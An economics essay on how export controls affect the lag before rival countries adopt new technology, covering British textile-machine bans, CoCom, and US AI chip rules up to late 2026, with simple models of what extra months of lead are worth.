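*The Spread of the Industrial Revolution, 1860-2000* (Clark, 2002) lists the first recorded use abroad of several British inventions. Earlier uses may have gone unrecorded.

| Invention | Britain | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 1772 | 1782 | 1775 |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 1783 | 1789 |
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1800 | 1799 | 1789 |
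| Power loom | 1800 | not listed | 1842 | 1811 |

The median delay in this table is 14 years. Clark writes that nobody knows how much of the delay came from the bans. In *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the economics writer Duncan Weldon reports a consensus among economic historians that the bans made copying more expensive and delayed it significantly but did not stop it.

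Even if the bans had caused the whole 14 years, Britain would have gained little. Its output at the time doubled about every 68 years, so 14 extra years of lag amounted to a fifth of a doubling, or 15 percent in relative size.

The bans also can't explain the longest lags. After 1843, British machine makers sold foreign customers complete packages of equipment, construction expertise, managers and trained workers. India could buy all of this and had a railway by 1853. Yet Clark notes that fewer than 1 percent of Indian workers had jobs in modern factories in 1931.

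Western governments probably did better during the Cold War, when they jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked. Weldon more cautiously calls the controls one of many things that held back productivity in the East.

CoCom had an advantage that today's controls lack. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* points out that the West had almost no trade or travel with the Soviet Union, whereas the American and Chinese technology industries are deeply connected. But modern governments enforce controls much better than eighteenth-century customs officers did, and many foreign companies now obey American rules for fear of penalties.

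### Closing one route at a time

A follower can't grow fast until its slowest input arrives, but it can usually get each input in more than one way. A control therefore lengthens the diffusion lag D only if it blocks the quickest way to get the slowest input.

Suppose a country can buy enough AI chips in three months, rent them abroad in four, smuggle them in ten, or learn to make them in sixty. A ban on sales adds one month to its wait. Stopping the rentals as well adds another six, and stopping the smuggling adds fifty more. But if the country has to wait two years for electricity anyway, the first two measures add nothing.

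The United States has closed these routes gradually. It began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. A rule from November 2023, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules for chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has also gradually restricted what ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, may sell to China.

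### The rules in late 2026

Policy on chips has both loosened and tightened this year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules on sales to China. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse a licence for any advanced AI chip. It now decides case by case for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and for others up to about that level. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer, an American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

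The government restricted the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

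"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The January rule covers chips with up to 21,000 units each, so the threshold equals about 570 of the fastest chips it covers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned data centres in those countries are largely exempt.

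Model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, now have less legal protection than chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. The companies that own the weights are now mostly responsible for protecting them.

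### A delay or a smaller supply?

The January limit restricts how many chips China gets, not when it gets them. If China bought the maximum number of H200s every year, it would always add half as many as the United States. That would put China one doubling behind even if the first shipment arrived immediately, just as using a technology half as heavily would. The real difference could be larger, because American companies can also buy newer chips, or smaller, because China makes its own.

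American models have led Chinese ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, which gives only a rough limit on what the controls have achieved so far. If Chinese developers would at best have drawn level without the controls, the controls have added at most seven months on average. Their actual effect could be close to zero, since the American companies started ahead. Comparing the gap before and after the controls would be hard, because the first chip controls came before almost all the models in question.

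That gap also measures only each country's best model. A developer might have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to run millions of copies of it in offices and factories. The controls could therefore reduce China's growth considerably while hardly changing its position on benchmarks.

### How technology gets out anyway

Smuggling can supply a research group with chips more easily than it can supply a whole economy. A research group may need a few thousand, but an economy that depends on AI needs a supply that grows every year, and large shipments are harder to hide. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make companies verify that their chips stay where the government has allowed them to be. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restrictions on chips and other hardware won't by themselves stop China from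 developing advanced AI.

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in somebody else's data centre and use them over the internet. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access. Rented chips are as useful as owned ones for training a model, but, as with rented models, the owner can cut off the customer.

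Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, requires only access to the other model. Forethought notes that any company selling such access gives foreign developers material to learn from. But distillation can't start until the leader offers the model to customers, so it doesn't shorten the months in which the leader uses the model privately. To prevent distillation completely, a leader would have to stop selling its best models and give up the revenue from them.

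Stealing the weights would be faster than any of these and would cut the software lag almost to zero. But the thief would get only the current version and would still need chips to run it. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from theft, and good security at AI companies stops a rival from making up for scarce chips by stealing a better model.

People carry knowledge too, as Slater did. In a discussion of the Forethought essay, Davidson noted that companies such as ASML keep important data on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. This makes the data harder to hack, but the employees become more valuable to a competitor.

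A follower can learn even from an announcement. Davidson's example is OpenAI's o1, a model that gives better answers by reasoning for longer first. OpenAI kept the details secret but published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing used for each answer, and he thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later, and Davidson says DeepSeek had copied and improved on American training techniques.

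The technology in physical products spreads more slowly, because the buyer has to take them apart and then learn to make every component. Davidson still considers it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few chips or robots to study. Weldon describes reports that China has begun producing its own lithography machines, heavily based on Dutch technology but of a less advanced type than ASML's best. He estimates that China's lithography industry is perhaps ten years behind ASML, which had a forty-year head start.

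### Do controls help the rival's own industry?

Several critics argue that export controls eventually shorten the lag. When a country can't buy a product, its own companies gain customers and a strong reason to learn to make it. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that American limits on chip sales may well have stimulated China's innovation rather than held it back. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* describes how foreign makers of satellites and encryption once won customers by advertising their products as free of American export rules.

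Weldon cites research on American restrictions from the 2000s and 2010s that supports part of this. Chinese imports of the restricted goods fell at first. Later, the affected Chinese companies spent more on research and held more patents. That is good evidence that they tried harder, but a company can file many patents and still be ten years behind.

Juhász and Steinwender find some support for the idea that wars and blockades in the nineteenth century helped countries build lasting industries by keeping out foreign competitors. They also cite work suggesting that this protection was not enough for countries without access to the technology. A ban on selling chips to China works a little like a Chinese tariff on American chips, since it leaves the market to Chinese chipmakers. Banning sales of chipmaking machines, however, deprives those chipmakers of technology they need. This history therefore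 suggests that the critics' argument is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking machines.

The effect of controls also depends on when very fast growth begins. Suppose controls deprive China of good chips until 2032 but lead it to build a complete chip industry by then, five years earlier than it would have without them. If very fast growth begins in 2028, the controls lengthen the lag when it matters most. If it begins in 2035, China will already have its own supply because of the controls, and the United States will have lost its means of applying pressure.

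### Who would have to cooperate?

Davidson's main doubt about a leading country outgrowing the rest of the world is that its government would have to block many of the foreign sales its own companies compete for. Blocking those sales would make the United States poorer in the short run but raise its share of future world output.

How much output would a leader give up for a longer lag, if it cared only about its share? If controls permanently reduce its output by some fraction but add a delay of ΔD, it comes out ahead as long as that fraction is below

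1 − 2^(−ΔD/T).

Six extra months of lag would leave a follower's economy about 1 percent smaller than it would otherwise be if economies double every 30 years, 7 percent smaller if they double every five years, and 29 percent smaller if they double every year. Faster growth would therefore make strict controls far more tempting to a government, but no more attractive to the companies that lose sales because of them.

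Davidson also thinks that shutting out other democracies to gain dominance would offend many Americans' values. He sees two ways a country might still shut others out. A small group could seize power and use obedient AIs to run the government and block trade. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

An alliance can restrict more suppliers than one country can, but any member can undermine it. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, which made them harder to track. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how investigators traced the improvement to advanced milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of CoCom's rules. The article predicts that conflicts between partners will return as controls expand and enforcement weakens.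 Allies have good reason to quarrel because the costs fall unequally. When the Netherlands restricts ASML, a Dutch company loses sales, while American companies gain much of any lead in AI.

Kokotajlo replies that leaks should become rarer once AIs, rather than people, hold the secrets. An AI system can't accept a job at a competitor, and its owner can record everything it does. If only a few employees understood the newest research, spies would have few people to recruit. This seems right about know-how that leaks slowly through conversations and job changes. But the knowledge would then be in files, and one successful theft could take all of it, so this kind of secrecy would probably make leaks rarer but larger.

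### Selling more instead

The American government is also pursuing nearly the opposite policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, the White House asked whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and described a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". The plan is to sell other countries a complete set of American chips, data storage and AI models.

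Letting foreign firms use American AI would shorten the lag before production speeds up abroad. A factory in Brazil that can use American AI immediately would not have to wait for a Brazilian or Chinese version. Profits and control could still stay in the United States, and foreign developers would have fewer customers to fund their research.

Promotion and restriction are compatible if they apply to different buyers or products. The November rule, for example, exempts American-owned data centres, so chips can still go to Malaysia or Brazil fairly easily if an American company owns the building. The H200 policy is harder to reconcile with a strategy of keeping China behind, although it may take some business away from Chinese chipmakers.

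### What a pause would cost

A leader can also shorten the lag by deliberately slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed model on sale. If the leading company lost 90 days and nobody else slowed down, almost all of that gap would disappear.

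The loss would probably be smaller, because the company could continue its research with older models. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. During a wait of W days, the company does only W/s days' worth of the work it could have done, so it loses

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets research back by 45 days. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait sets it back by 81 days. Waiting therefore delays research most when AI speeds it up most, which is also when a government would most want time for safety checks.

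These losses add up if each generation of models requires a new wait. Two 45-day losses a year would use up the open-weight gap in about a year and the seven-month gap with China in a little over two years. Some followers would also slow down, since they learn from the leader's published results and train on its models' outputs. Six months of extra lag from export controls could offset four of these waits without reducing the leader's original advantage. If China accepted the same rule, the waits would not need to change the gap between the two countries.

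### What are a few extra months worth?

Suppose a country has a quarter of world output and a seven-month lead over everyone else, and controls add six months to that lead. The table ignores growth elsewhere during the lag.

| Leader's doubling time | Extra relative gain from 6 months | Final share with a 7-month lag | Final share with 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.07 times | 27% | 28% |
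| 1 year | 1.4 times | 33% | 41% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% | over 99.9% |

At a doubling time of five years, the extra six months make almost no difference. Even a full extra year would increase the leader's relative size by only 15 percent, and it could easily lose more than that from reduced trade.

When output doubles every year, six months make a large difference, but the leader still produces less than half of world output. To reach half, it would need a total lag of 19 months, so the controls would have to add 12 months to the existing seven.

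If output doubled every month, the original seven-month lag would already give the leader a 98 percent share, so keeping that lag would matter far more than lengthening it. If a theft cut the lag to one month, the leader's share would be 40 percent. Enforcement would also have to become much faster. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, and output would grow eightfold in that time.
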